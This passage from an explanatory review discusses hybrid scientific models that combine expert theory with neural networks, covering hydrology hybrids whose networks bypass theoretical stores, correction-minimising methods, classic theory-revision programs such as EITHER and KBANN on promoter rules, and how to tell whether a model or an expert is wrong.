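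### How the network bypassed the stores

In one catchment (73014), the nonsense hybrid had the lowest entropy and the plausible one had the highest. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues plotted the stores and parameters to find out why.

The amount of water in the nonsense model's groundwater store stayed almost constant, so the store passed on nearly as much water as it received. The network had in effect removed it. The soil's capacity, *s*_max, closely followed the amount of water in the soil, *s*. When the two are equal, the soil is full and any additional water runs straight out. This left roughly a single store with a delay. The soil capacity averaged 83.5 mm, compared with 398.6 mm for the parameter of the same name in the version with constant parameters.

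The plausible theory fared little better. The network stopped using the theory's groundwater store and sent most of the water through the fast store. Yet the theory with constant parameters was already accurate in this catchment, and adding the network improved the predictions only slightly. Someone comparing the two flow curves would have no reason to suspect that the model had changed inside. In *Physics-constrained or physics-ignored?*, Guthke, Álvarez Chaves and colleagues (2026) call this kind of overwriting "silent".

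They also see some promise in it, because the network may reveal a simpler and better theory. In the simulations, they gave the network a theory with an unnecessary threshold, and the network set the threshold to zero. A hydrologist could test a simpler theory of catchment 73014 by deleting the bypassed stores and fitting the rest with constant parameters. If the smaller model predicted about as well, that would be evidence that those stores aren't needed to explain the catchment's flow.

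### What the entropy measure can miss

Low entropy can mean that the theory is right or that the network can easily override it. The nonsense hybrid had the lowest median entropy of the three, apparently because the network can easily turn its chain of stores into something else. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues therefore recommend also looking at the parameters. When entropy is low, nearly constant parameters suggest a sound theory, while parameters that cancel a store suggest that the network has replaced the theory.

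High entropy is also hard to interpret, because it measures how much the network does rather than how far the model has moved from the theory. In one test, the network could change only β, and the other seven parameters of the plausible theory stayed constant. This model stayed closer to the hydrologists' theory than the full hybrid did, but its entropy was much higher because the network had to make every repair through β.

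Another difficulty is that the entropy depends on the scale of the hidden states. An LSTM can, in principle, make nearly the same predictions with hidden states half as large and output weights twice as large. With 64 hidden states, that change would lower the entropy by 44, which is more than the gap between the LSTM and the plausible hybrid. The simulations suggest that training doesn't usually produce such arbitrary differences, but those networks were small and their data had no noise. A referee for Álvarez Chaves and colleagues' paper also asked whether the results would hold with a different number of hidden units.

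The same referee objected that the comparison treats the theory as an aid to the network, when many hydrologists want the reverse. These hydrologists may value a constraint that makes evaporation or soil moisture more realistic even if it doesn't improve predictions of river flow. This is a fair objection to judging hybrids by flow alone, but it applies only if the constraint still has an effect after training, and in catchment 73014 much of the constraint no longer had an effect.

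Álvarez Chaves and colleagues also tested a design closer to an added correction, in which an LSTM receives the fitted theory's stores and output as extra inputs. This design was nearly as accurate as the LSTM alone. The nonsense model's output lowered the LSTM's entropy in nearly 80% of catchments, more often than the plausible model's did. The nonsense model may have supplied a useful delay, but nobody has yet explained the result.

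### Keeping the correction small

If the trouble is that the learned part can do too much, an obvious remedy is to make it do as little as possible. APHYNITY, a method that Yuan Yin, Vincent Le Guen and colleagues published in 2021, does this for theories written as equations of motion. Many combinations of theory and correction fit the same data, and APHYNITY looks for the one with the smallest correction:

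minimise the size of g, subject to f + g fitting the data

This rules out the worst outcome, in which the network makes the predictions without any contribution from the theory. It can also give a unique answer where fitting alone would not.

A related approach adds a penalty on the learned part to the loss. *Hybrid Generative Modeling for Incomplete Physics* (Singh, Falkiewicz and Kalousis, 2025) cites 2023 work by Naoya Takeishi and Alexandros Kalousis, who concluded that hybrids need such regularisation to keep the network from overriding the theory. But a penalty on the correction is also a form of anchoring, with its own anchor strength. In the earlier example of a river that loses a fifth of its water underground, the correction should be −0.2 cm of flow for each centimetre of surplus. With λ = 400, it would be −0.04. A modeller who doesn't account for the penalty's effect would underestimate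 the error in the theory.

APHYNITY avoids this problem if it fits the data fully, but the theory's parameters can still absorb the error. O'Hagan's machine, which loses work to friction, has a true efficiency of 0.65. At that value, the correction needed for efforts up to 4 is about 13% of the theory's prediction (comparing root-mean-square sizes). The correction is smallest at an efficiency of about 0.565, where it is only 3.5% of the prediction. Choosing the smallest correction therefore gives the wrong efficiency and makes the theory's error look almost four times smaller than it is.

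If the machine instead lost a tenth of its work at every level of effort, the smallest correction would be zero, even though the theory would still leave out the mechanism that wastes the work.

A pendulum shows when the rule can be trusted. Suppose the theory includes gravity but not friction. Friction always opposes the pendulum's motion, and the pendulum passes each position in both directions, so the effect at any given position nearly cancels over a full swing. Changing the strength of gravity can't reproduce friction's effect, so the smallest correction is close to the true friction. If the pendulum is under water and its bob is five times as dense as water, buoyancy cancels a fifth of the bob's weight at every position. A theory with gravity a fifth too weak fits this perfectly, so the correction would include the water's drag but not the buoyancy.

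So a small correction shows that the theory, with its parameters adjusted, can match the system's behavior over the observed range. It doesn't show that the theory is sound unless someone has measured the parameters separately, or adjusting them couldn't make up for a missing mechanism.

### Reporting the size of the correction

Some modellers report how large the correction is relative to the theory. Carli, Clement and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid System Identification of Electric Freight Transition Dynamics*, call this the hybrid contribution ratio:

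$$\rho = \frac{\|g\|}{\|f\|}$$

They treat a ratio far below 1 as desirable and a ratio of 1 or more as a sign that the network dominates. Their model describes how haulage companies switch to electric lorries, and its ratio settled at about 0.14. The "theory" was a set of simple equations that they had fitted to a larger simulation, so the ratio is not evidence about an expert's beliefs. They also refitted the equations and the network together at the end, so the equations' coefficients could again have absorbed errors.

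A single ratio can hide a failure in one variable. On new starting conditions, nine of the model's twelve variables followed the simulation closely, but one had a typical error of 30%. Carli and colleagues attribute this to an abrupt switch in the simulation that smooth equations can't reproduce. The ratio also depends on training. It began at 0.0036 because they had set the network's output layer to zero, and it rose as they trained on longer stretches of time.

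A large ratio doesn't prove that the theory is bad either. If a strong motor drives the pendulum, the motor's force may exceed gravity's even though the theory describes gravity perfectly. The ratio is most useful when a modeller calculates it separately for different conditions, then repeats the calculation with the theory's parameters fixed at independently measured values. If the ratio then rises from 3.5% to 13%, as it would for the machine, the parameters had been hiding most of the error.

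### Can the learned part have a definite meaning?

Many recent hybrids are generative models. They take a recording of a system and infer two sets of hidden numbers, one for the theory's parameters and one for whatever the learned part has to represent. They then use both to generate the system's behaviour. Ye, Toloubidokhti and colleagues (2026) ask in *On the Identifiability of Hybrid Deep Generative Models* whether the data can determine these numbers.

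We generally can't see the repair by inspecting the learned part, because very different internal descriptions can fit the data equally well. Suppose a hidden number represents friction and follows a bell curve centred on zero. Reversing its sign leaves the distribution unchanged, and a flexible network can undo the reversal when it generates the data. Many more complicated changes work the same way. The theory's parameters don't have this problem on their own, because the form of the equation is fixed, but a flexible learned part can override their effect.

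Ye and colleagues simulated pendulums with friction and a driving force and gave the models a theory that contained only gravity. They tested their own method and APHYNITY, a regularised hybrid that Takeishi and Kalousis proposed in 2021. They had to add a network to APHYNITY to infer the parameters, because the original assumes a single setting. Each model first reconstructed a swing it had seen, then predicted a different swing of the same pendulum. The table shows mean squared errors.

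| Method | Reconstructing a swing | Predicting another swing | Theory's parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| APHYNITY | 0.052 | 2.37 | 0.070 |
| Regularised hybrid | 0.027 | 1.74 | 0.041 |
| Ye and colleagues' method | 0.029 | 0.069 | 0.016 |

The regularised hybrid reconstructed the swings slightly better than Ye and colleagues' method, but its error on a new swing was 25 times as large. A good fit to the original swings was therefore weak evidence that the model had identified the pendulum.

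Their method gives the model several recordings known to come from the same system, so whatever it infers has to work for all of them. They prove that this determines the learned part's hidden numbers, up to a linear mixing, if training covers enough different systems and different hidden numbers always produce different data. For three missing quantities, each with a mean and a variance, training requires 3 × 2 + 1 = 7 systems. In the experiment, the hidden numbers matched the true quantities well at seven systems, and the match levelled off from eight.

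The proof doesn't guarantee that the theory's own parameters are right. If every pendulum in the training set were underwater and had the same density, the same weakened gravity would fit all the recordings. The method also needs labels showing which recordings belong together. Ye and colleagues had no labels for videos of a real double pendulum, so they used the seven preceding clips instead. Their method predicted new clips about as well as it reconstructed old ones, while the errors of the other two methods grew by a factor of a hundred to a thousand. Like the test on a second drink, this check doesn't require knowing the true parameters.

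Singh, Falkiewicz and Kalousis consider cases where nobody can pair a simulation with its real counterpart. Their method transforms a collection of simulated outcomes to resemble the collection of real ones, while changing each simulation as little as possible. They point out that matching the collections isn't enough, because a model could make slow pendulums fast and fast ones slow and still get the right mixture.

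They therefore checked each result against the correct outcome for its parameters. On a simulated pendulum, the hybrid's error was 0.0096, compared with 0.089 for the same method with no theory built in. In two other tests, a hybrid without the minimal-change rule did about as well as theirs, so most of the benefit there probably came from the theory.

### The case for hybrids

When the theory is incomplete but what it includes is correct, hybrids can help considerably. Singh, Lavda and colleagues (2026), in *Variational Grey-Box Dynamics Matching*, removed terms from known equations and trained models on 10 to 1,000 examples. In one test, the theory of an electrical circuit included the capacitor and the inductor but not the resistor. At every training set size, the hybrids had lower errors than matching networks without a theory.

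With the most data, their hybrid had less than half the error of the best theory-free network on the Lorenz system, a simple set of equations with chaotic behaviour. On the other three systems, its advantage ranged from about 5% to 19%. An older hybrid did worse than the best theory-free network on three of the four systems, so including a correct partial theory doesn't guarantee an improvement. The theories had only omissions, so these tests don't show what happens when an expert supplies a false term.

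Floods larger than any in the training data are a harder test. *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model* compared an LSTM, the HBV bucket model and a hybrid of the two on 531 American catchments. The researchers trained the LSTM and the hybrid only on years when a river's flow stayed below the level it exceeds about once in five years, then tested them on years when the flow exceeded that level. Over all the test years, the median NSE was 0.75 for the LSTM, 0.71 for the hybrid and 0.64 for HBV.

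In the most extreme cases the hybrid had slightly lower errors than the LSTM and produced higher peaks. One reason is that an LSTM's prediction has a ceiling, while the hybrid's buckets can hold and release any amount of water. The LSTM's output is a weighted sum of hidden states that can't go above 1 or below −1, so no amount of rain can raise the prediction beyond a fixed value. Here the ceiling was about 84 mm a day, and a few of the largest observed flows were between 200 and 400 mm.

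The advantage was small. For floods rarer than once in 25 years, the LSTM's and the hybrid's median errors differed by less than the variation between training runs with different random starts. For the rarest floods, all the models had errors of around 60%. Leaving large floods out of training had also lowered the highest flow the LSTM could predict, so the problem should be smaller in ordinary use.

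The hybrid's theory had a fault that the network couldn't fully repair. In HBV, heavy rain can't run straight into the river, because all water first passes through a store that releases it gradually. In the dry centre of the country, where rain from intense storms can run straight off the surface, the LSTM tended to do better than the hybrid. The hybrid contained 16 copies of HBV, and the network could vary only two of the thirteen parameters in each copy from day to day. During intense storms, one of those two, β, reached the limit of its allowed range. This limited the hybrid's accuracy, but it also showed where the theory was failing. If the researchers had let more parameters vary, the predictions might have improved, but this sign of the fault might have disappeared.

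## Did programs built to correct expert rules find the experts' mistakes?

A hybrid model can correct for a theory's errors while leaving the theory unchanged. In the 1990s, several research groups instead wrote programs that edit the theory until it agrees with examples, an approach called theory revision. The expert theory (a "domain theory" in this literature) is usually a set of if-then rules, and the program returns a corrected set that the expert can read. These programs exposed at least one rule that its author was ready to give up, but many of their repairs only fixed errors introduced by translating expert knowledge into strict logic.

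### How EITHER edits rules

A set of rules is too strict if it misses true cases because a rule is missing or has an unnecessary condition, and too loose if it admits false cases because a condition is missing or a whole rule is wrong. In *A Multistrategy Approach to Theory Refinement*, Mooney and Ourston (1994) describe EITHER, a program that corrects both faults.

One example uses rules for recognising cups. A cup must be stable, liftable and open at the top. A liftable object must be light and graspable. An object is graspable if it has a handle, is small and made of styrofoam, or is small and ceramic. Suppose the expert forgets the handle rule. EITHER receives six labelled objects, three of them cups, and works as follows.

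1. It tries to prove from the rules that each object is a cup. Two of the cups have handles but aren't small, so their proofs fail.
2. It works out which conditions it would have to drop for the failed proofs to succeed. Dropping "small" from the ceramic rule would be enough for both cups. Dropping both "small" and "styrofoam" from the styrofoam rule would also work.
3. It picks the edit that fixes the most objects per condition dropped, which is the change to the ceramic rule.
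4. It tests that edit on all six objects. One of the other objects now counts as a cup, so EITHER rejects the edit.
5. Only then does it learn a new rule. It passes the two misclassified cups and the three other objects to ID3, a program that builds decision trees from examples. Having a handle is the only single feature that separates the two groups, so ID3 produces the missing rule.

When rules are too loose, EITHER finds the rule used in the most false proofs and tries deleting it. If deleting it would lose a true case, EITHER keeps the rule and adds a condition to it.

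When the examples contain no errors, the revised rules are guaranteed to classify all of them correctly. The basic version cannot reject an example as wrong and keep the rules, so a mislabelled example can also cause it to edit the rules. Mooney and Ourston developed a variant that copes with such errors by fitting the examples only partly.

### The promoter test

The best-known test of theory revision comes from molecular biology. A promoter is a stretch of DNA just before a gene, where a protein attaches to begin copying the gene. The biologist Mick Noordewier drew up rules for recognising promoters from the scientific literature. His rules require the right "contact" and "conformation". For contact, the DNA must match one of four patterns about 35 letters before the gene starts and one of four others about 10 letters before it. For conformation, it must match one of four further patterns,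 each of which specifies between 3 and 17 letters.

The data consisted of 53 promoters and 53 other sequences, each 57 letters long. The original rules recognised none of the promoters but were right about all the other sequences, so their accuracy was 50%.

Mooney and Ourston trained EITHER on up to 80 sequences and tested it on 26 others, averaging over 21 random splits. Accuracy rose by 35 percentage points, to about 85%. ID3 alone, without the expert theory, did worse at every training size they plotted. It needed over 60 more examples than EITHER to reach 75% accuracy, so the theory was useful even though it recognised no promoters.

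EITHER made most of its corrections by deleting conditions, and it removed the conformation requirement entirely. Noordewier agreed, saying the requirement had been only weakly justified when he introduced it. This is the clearest case of theory revision finding an expert's mistake, although the evidence is his opinion of his own rule, not a laboratory test. *Bias-Driven Revision of Logical Domain Theories* (Koppel, Feldman and Segre, 1994) also reports that EITHER occasionally failed to remove the requirement, particularly when it had more training examples.

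### Turning rules into a network and back

In *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik (1994) used the same rules as the starting point for a neural network. Their program, KBANN, creates a unit for each conclusion in the rules. As in the earlier flood-warning example, each condition gets a weight of 4, and the unit switches on only if all the rule's conditions hold. If several rules lead to the same conclusion, the threshold is 2, so any one of them is enough. KBANN then adds links with weights near zero so that the network can learn to use letters missing from the rules.

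Before training, the network gives the same answers as the rules, with near certainty. This makes the expert's mistakes hard to correct with the usual squared error, because the training signal shrinks when a unit is almost fully on or off, even if its answer is wrong. If the network outputs 0.01 for a sequence that is a promoter, squared error produces a signal of about 0.01. Towell and Shavlik switched to cross-entropy, which produces a signal more than a hundred times as strong.

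They also experimented with a penalty on departures from the expert's weights:

$$\lambda\sum_i \frac{(w_i-w_i^{\text{start}})^2}{1+(w_i-w_i^{\text{start}})^2}$$

Changing a weight by 1 adds 0.5λ to the penalty, and changing it by 10 adds 0.99λ. The penalty therefore favours a few large changes over many small ones, which makes the trained network easier to interpret. The paper's experiments don't use this penalty.

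Vidal's *Combining Inductive and Analytical Learning* reports that KBANN made 4 errors on 106 promoter examples, compared with 8 for an ordinary network. The rules helped most when data were scarce. Towell and Shavlik found that KBANN's error rate was about 20 percentage points lower than the ordinary network's with small training sets and about four points lower with the largest set.

KBANN was also tested on a second problem, finding the points where cells cut out superfluous stretches of DNA, with 3,190 examples. It again did much better than the ordinary network with little data, but its error rate was two points higher with the largest training set. Towell and Shavlik suggest that the rules may have kept the network from finding a very different solution. Another possible reason is that the rules for this problem were sparse and gave the network little to build on. If the first explanation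 is right, starting from expert rules can limit a model's accuracy even when nothing in the loss penalizes it for departing from the theory.

A trained KBANN network for promoters has about 3,000 links, so nobody can read the corrections directly. In *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik extract rules from the network by grouping links with similar weights, replacing each weight with its group's average and discarding groups that never affect the answer. They then retrain the thresholds. In their example, conditions A, C and F have weights of about 6.1, four other conditions have weights of about 1.1, and the threshold is 10.9. Any two of A, C and F exceed the threshold with a total of 12.2, but one of them plus all four other conditions reaches only 10.5. The four other conditions therefore never affect the answer, and the unit becomes a rule that is true when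 at least two of A, C and F are true.

The extracted rules were at least as accurate on new sequences as the network, and they didn't include conformation. So two quite different methods dropped the same part of the theory, although both learned from the same 106 sequences. The extracted rules also confirmed that the letters in the contact patterns matter, but they no longer required a perfect match.

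### Were the rules wrong, or only too strict?

Koppel and colleagues tested how much of this improvement came from learning. They kept the original promoter rules, including conformation, and gave each part a default weight. They then ranked the 106 sequences by how close the rules came to classifying each one as a promoter, and labelled the top half as promoters. This method classified 94.3% of the sequences correctly without any training examples.

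The cut-off relied on knowing that exactly half of the sequences were promoters. The ranking was still very good, since the top 47 sequences were all promoters and the bottom 47 were all non-promoters. The theory therefore contained most of the information needed to recognise promoters, even though it had recognised none. Its main fault was requiring every condition to hold exactly, and that requirement may have come from the logical format rather than from anything biologists believed.

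This weakens the case against conformation. Under strict logic, a promoter that misses one letter of a conformation pattern fails the whole pattern, which strongly favors deleting the requirement even if the pattern is useful evidence. However, KBANN's network could have kept conformation as partial evidence, but the rules extracted from it left conformation out.

The examples may also have been part of the problem. Koppel and colleagues found 13 sequences that differed substantially from the rest. Their program was 99.2% accurate in cross-validation on the other 93, but when they trained it on those 93 and tested it on the 13, accuracy was below 40%. The 13 may have wrong labels, or they may follow rules that nobody had written down, but EITHER has to fit them in both cases.

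Mooney and Ourston's other test, on soybean diseases, has a similar problem. The experts' original rules gave each symptom a weight and diagnosed 73% of cases correctly. To turn the rules into strict logic, the team dropped every symptom with a weight below 0.8, and accuracy fell to 12.3%. The team raised it to 51% by choosing the closest match when no rule fitted exactly. EITHER then added 26 points, bringing accuracy to about 77%. That is a large improvement on the rules EITHER was given, but only about four points better than the experts' original rules.

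### The smallest edit

Theory revision programs usually try to change as little as possible. Richards and Mooney (1995) point out in *Automated Refinement of First-Order Horn-Clause Domain Theories* that a program without such a preference could delete every rule and memorise the examples. Their program, FORTE, handles rules about relations, such as "X is the father of Y if X is a parent of Y and X is male". It marks the places where proofs go wrong, counts how many examples a change at each place could fix, and makes the edit that most improves accuracy. If two edits tie, it picks the one that leaves the smaller theory. Richards and Mooney used it to debug students' programs and to revise a model of part of the Space Shuttle's control system.

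Researchers can measure the size of a revision by its edit distance, the number of additions and deletions needed to turn one set of rules into another. UC Irvine's *Theory Revision* lists edit distance alongside accuracy as a way to evaluate revision programs. A group at the University of Texas at Austin showed that the number of examples an ideal program needs grows roughly in proportion to the edit distance between the expert's theory and the correct one. Making the smallest possible revision is therefore sensible if the expert is nearly right, but it can still result in the wrong edit.

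Suppose a doctor's rule is "infected if fever and cough", and the program has data on ten patients. Two revisions fit all ten. One deletes "fever", and the other adds a second rule, "infected if cough and low oxygen".

| Patients | Fever | Cough | Low oxygen | Infected? | Original rule | "Fever" deleted | Second rule added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Any | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
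| 3 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Any | No | Any | No | No | No | No |
| Possible eleventh | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No |

EITHER would delete "fever". It would find that the deletion corrects all three missed infections, check that no uninfected patient is then classified as infected, and stop before trying a new rule. FORTE would also choose the deletion, because both revisions are equally accurate and the deletion leaves a smaller theory.

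The revised rule would then diagnose an infection in anyone with a cough. An uninfected patient with a cough, normal oxygen and no fever would disprove it, but the ten cases include no such patient. If the doctor added one and reran EITHER, the program would reject the deletion and learn a rule about low oxygen. Whether that rule also required a cough would depend on whether the data included an uninfected patient with low oxygen and no cough.

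The smallest edit to the text also changes more diagnoses than a longer edit does. Three yes-or-no symptoms can occur in eight combinations, and the original rule diagnoses infection in two of them. Deleting one word changes the diagnosis for two more combinations, while adding a rule changes it for only one. A doctor who wanted to stay close to the original diagnoses would choose the longer edit. A program could report both revisions and describe a patient whom they would diagnose differently.

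### Letting the expert say which rules to trust

Koppel and colleagues replace the count of edits with the expert's own confidence. In their program, PTR (Probabilistic Theory Revision), each part of the theory has a probability, *p*, of needing no repair. Every example raises or lowers these probabilities, and the program edits a part when its probability falls below a threshold. The score of a revision is

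$$\prod_{\text{parts kept}} p \;\times \prod_{\text{parts changed}} (1-p)$$

The program is designed to find the least "radical" revision that fits the examples, meaning the most probable one.

Suppose the doctor is 99% sure that fever belongs in the rule, but only 80% sure that the list of rules is complete. If we leave out the factors that both revisions share, deleting "fever" scores 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008. Adding a rule scores 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.198, so it is about 25 times as probable despite being longer. This helps if the doctor's confidence is well placed. But if the doctor is 99% sure of a wrong condition, PTR will tend to change other parts of the theory first.

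Complete confidence in a rule amounts to protecting it from any change. Argamon-Engelson and Koppel study this case in *Tractability of Theory Patching*. The expert marks some parts of the theory as open and the rest as closed, and the program may edit only the open parts. In their version of the cup rules, an object is graspable if it has a handle, or if it is small, ceramic and dry. The expert opens the handle rule to deletion or extra conditions, and opens the condition "ceramic" as well. If the program is given a small, dry cup that isn't ceramic, it can delete "ceramic".

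No permitted edit, however, can make the theory accept a large cup without a handle, because the requirements for a handle and for small size are both closed. Argamon-Engelson and Koppel call such an example "stably misclassified", and the procedure reports failure. The failure is useful because it shows that either a protected part of the theory or the example itself is wrong. A program free to edit any part of the theory would have changed it to fit the example and reported no failure.

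But an error in a protected rule doesn't always cause a failure. Suppose a protected rule defines fever as a temperature above 39°C, and the three infected patients without "fever" had temperatures of 38.5°C. The threshold is wrong, but the program can't change it. If the program can edit the diagnosis rule, it can delete "fever" from that rule and fit all ten patients. It then reports success, but the threshold is still wrong and the edit record shows a change to a rule that was sound. Failed patching is therefore good evidence of an error, but the protected rules can still be wrong when patching succeeds.

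Experts may also protect rules for reasons other than being sure they are right. Richards and Mooney let users shield part of a theory from FORTE, partly because FORTE then has fewer possible revisions to consider and runs faster. Checking whether any permitted revision exists can be very slow, but Argamon-Engelson and Koppel give an efficient method for theories whose parts act independently and whose edits each shift the answers in only one direction.

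### What an edited rule lets an expert check

An expert can dispute an edited rule. Deleting the conformation condition implies that promoters don't need those patterns, and Noordewier could respond to that. But if a weight in KBANN's network falls from 4 to 2.7, nobody can tell from that number alone whether the unit still requires the condition, because that also depends on the threshold and the unit's other links.

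Extracting rules from the network helps, but the labels need checking. Towell and Shavlik assume that a unit keeps its meaning during training, so the unit for the pattern 35 letters before the gene still represents that pattern afterward. They report that this held in their trained networks. In the hybrid river models, however, "soil capacity" kept its name after the network had changed what it represented.

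A readable edit can also be wrong. Koppel and colleagues demonstrate PTR on invented rules for buying shares in a soft drink company. Under one rule, demand will rise if a product is popular and has an established market. After seeing six examples, PTR adds the condition that a celebrity endorses the product, because this separates one example that needed the rule from two that the rule got wrong. An investor who reads the new rule can see that it rests on very little evidence and ask for more cases. The correction would be much harder to question if it were spread over many weights.

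The more edits a program makes, the more an expert has to judge. On the promoter problem, PTR made an average of about 11 revisions with 20 training examples and 22 with 100. The final theory had 36 conditions instead of the original 83, but an expert would still have to judge about 22 changes, some of them made only to fit unusual sequences.

The Texas group also applied theory revision to students' mistakes. Their tutoring program, ASSERT, starts with correct rules and edits them until they reproduce a student's wrong answers. The edits describe what the student misunderstands. In a test with 100 students learning C++, those who received feedback based on these edits did significantly better afterwards than those who were taught the material again. This suggests that such edits can identify a person's mistakes well enough to help correct them, at least when someone already knows the right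 rules.

### Rules with neural networks inside

The early programs can only use features that someone has named. *Propositional Theory Revision through Neural Concept Invention* (Bocklandt, Derkinderen and colleagues, 2026) extends theory revision to images, sound and other raw data. In its example, the task is to find photographs of birds or fish taken by Alice or Bob. The expert's rule identifies birds by their hollow bones, so it misses penguins. The program, NeTheR, can delete a condition, add one from the named features or insert a "neural concept", a small neural network that takes the photograph as input and returns a probability. Nobody specifies what this network should detect, but it might learn to recognise wings.

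NeTheR can calculate the effect of an ordinary edit exactly, but it can't measure how well a neural concept works without training it. It therefore estimates the concept's F1 score, which combines how many of the model's positive answers are right with how many of the actual positives it finds, from the best and worst possible cases. If a neural concept could bring the score anywhere from 0.60 to 0.90, and earlier networks came 70% of the way from the worst case to the best, the expected score is 0.81. NeTheR subtracts the score of the best ordinary edit and divides by the standard deviation of the estimate, a formula borrowed from finance. If the best ordinary edit would score 0.80, the result is slightly positive, so NeTheR tries the neural concept first. An expected gain of 0.01 is thus enough for it to choose an unreadable network over a readable condition, though it keeps the network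 only if the score on a separate validation set improves.

Bocklandt and colleagues tested NeTheR on nine datasets. In one experiment, they generated correct theories and removed variables from them to imitate an expert's incomplete knowledge. NeTheR raised the average F1 score on every dataset, by 0.07 to 0.15. In the other experiment, the starting theory was a decision tree learned from data. The score rose on the six image datasets but fell on the three music and time-series datasets. The table shows how much each type of edit contributed on average across both experiments.

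| Type of edit | Images, new data | Music and time series, validation data | Music and time series, new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a named condition | +0.02 | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| Removing a condition | +0.03 | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| Inserting a neural concept | +0.04 | +0.14 | −0.07 |

On music and time series, the neural concepts looked like by far the best edits during revision but then made predictions worse. The music and time-series networks learned from scratch, while the image networks had the advantage of pretraining on other images.

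Bocklandt and colleagues added this breakdown because a reviewer asked for it. The first version of their paper, *Neurosymbolic Theory Revision through Predicate Invention*, described NeTheR as the only method with consistent, statistically significant improvements in every setting. The reviewer, Gustav Šír, who signed his reviews, objected that scores had fallen on some datasets, that the correct theories had the structure NeTheR was designed to search for, and that a rule containing an undefined concept is not really interpretable. Bocklandt and colleagues also narrowed their claims in response. In his second review, Šír recommended acceptance but concluded that the ordinary edits accounted for most of the improvement and that the neural concepts were a useful but fragile addition. He also suspected that NeTheR overfitted by checking so many candidates against the same validation data.

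The first experiment also doesn't show whether NeTheR would recognise a condition that an expert had wrongly included, because removing variables creates a theory with gaps, not one with a false belief. In replies published in the journal Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence, Bocklandt and colleagues say that users can protect parts of a theory by restricting where NeTheR may make edits. A neural concept makes an error in a protected rule easier to hide, because the concept can compensate for the error elsewhere without stating any new condition.

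An expert can still see where NeTheR inserted a neural concept, which most hybrid models don't show. NeTheR also identifies which training examples an edit at that point could affect. In the bird example, an expert could look at the photographs whose classification changed. If they were all penguins, the expert could replace the network with a named condition and test it on new photographs. If they had nothing obvious in common, the expert would have good reason to keep the original rule.

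## When model and expert disagree, how can one tell who is wrong?

An expert can look through the photographs that NeTheR reclassified and see what the program changed, but still has to decide whether the old rule was wrong. A disagreement between a model and an expert has at least five possible causes, and only one is a mistake in the expert's theory.

Suppose a hydrologist's bucket model predicts a large flood after a storm, while an unanchored network trained on the same river's records predicts a small one.

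| Cause | How it could arise here | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong theory | Storm water drains underground into the next valley | Dye poured into the ground here comes up in the next valley |
| Faulty measurements | The flow gauge reads too low in fast water | A second instrument at the same spot gives higher flows |
| Wrong training target | The network learned daily average flows, but the hydrologist means the day's peak | Retraining the network on peaks removes the disagreement |
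| Confounding | A dam operator upstream holds water back in big storms | The river rises sharply in storms when the operator does nothing |
| Model error | The training data contain very few large storms | The network's predictions fail on new storms |

Confounding here means something missing from the model's inputs explains the pattern the model learned. The dam could also count as a mechanism missing from the theory. Which description fits depends on whether the hydrologist wants to predict the river as people manage it or as it would behave if left alone.

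A test on held-out records from the same river can't separate most of these causes, so finding the right one requires a different kind of observation. The network would beat the bucket model if the theory were wrong, but also if the gauge were faulty, because the test data come from the same gauge, or if the dam operator kept behaving in the same way.

### A correct law and a faulty record

Water is conserved, so conventional river models have to balance rain and flow records, even when those records are faulty. In 2020, the hydrologist Keith Beven suggested that this requirement might explain why the models do worse than LSTMs.

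*On strictly enforced mass conservation constraints for modelling the Rainfall-Runoff process* (Frame, Kratzert and colleagues, 2023) tested this with two American rainfall records, Daymet and NLDAS. The records disagree about long-term totals, mostly in the eastern half of the country, so at least one must be wrong there. The team used each record to train an ordinary LSTM and a mass-conserving one, and to fit a conventional bucket-type model to each catchment. The table gives the median NSE for 530 catchments over ten years kept out of training.

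| Rainfall record | Ordinary LSTM | Mass-conserving LSTM | Conventional model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daymet | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| NLDAS | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.67 |

With Daymet, the ordinary LSTM led the conventional model by 0.12, and enforcing conservation reduced that lead by only 0.01. With NLDAS, it didn't reduce the lead at all. On a related score, the ordinary LSTM did better than the conserving one in 323 of 531 catchments with Daymet, but in only 249 with NLDAS. So enforcing conservation did some harm with one record, but it explains little of the conventional model's poor performance.

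The share looks larger when measured by mutual information, which is how much information the predictions give about the observed flow. With Daymet, the three models scored 0.40, 0.37 and 0.33, so conservation could account for up to 0.03 of the 0.07 gap between the first and last. Frame and colleagues treat the difference between the two networks as an upper limit on the harm, because the networks also differ in how they handle unmeasured water.

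That handling may help explain why the conserving network lost so little. It can't create water, but it can move water into memory cells that never feed the river. *A Deep Learning Architecture for Conservative Dynamical Systems* describes this as a way to enforce conservation loosely when nobody has measured evaporation or seepage. If a rain record is too high, the network can put the excess in those cells too.

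The conventional model's errors gave the best clue about which rainfall record was wrong. The model predicted too much flow across the eastern United States when run with Daymet, but had no such consistent error with NLDAS. Frame and colleagues conclude that Daymet probably overstates the rainfall. The ordinary LSTM's errors in total flow looked similar with both records because it had learned to compensate, so a modeller who used only that network would have had little reason to suspect the data. This inference assumes that the conventional model is roughly right about evaporation, and comparing the records with independent rain gauges would be a more direct test.

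Both networks nevertheless predicted flow better with Daymet than with NLDAS. A biased record can contain more information than a less biased one if the bias is regular enough for a network to learn.

Enforcing conservation can do far more damage in individual catchments. In Britain, the mass-conserving hybrid scored below zero in 44 catchments, while the LSTM did so in 3. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues report that 37 of the 44 were also the worst catchments for the bucket model on its own, which they take as a sign of faulty input data.

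The overlap makes it unlikely that the hybrid's network was to blame, but besides using the same rainfall data, the hybrid and the bucket model both assume that water enters a catchment only as rain or snow. Suppose the gauges record 700 mm of rain in a year, 400 mm evaporates and the river carries 500 mm. A model that conserves water and has the right evaporation can't predict more than 300 mm of river flow, plus any water already in its stores. The other 200 mm could be rain that the gauges missed or groundwater from the next valley. Another rain gauge could show which. In either case the conservation law is right, but the modeller has applied it without counting all the water that came in.

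### Patients who received different care

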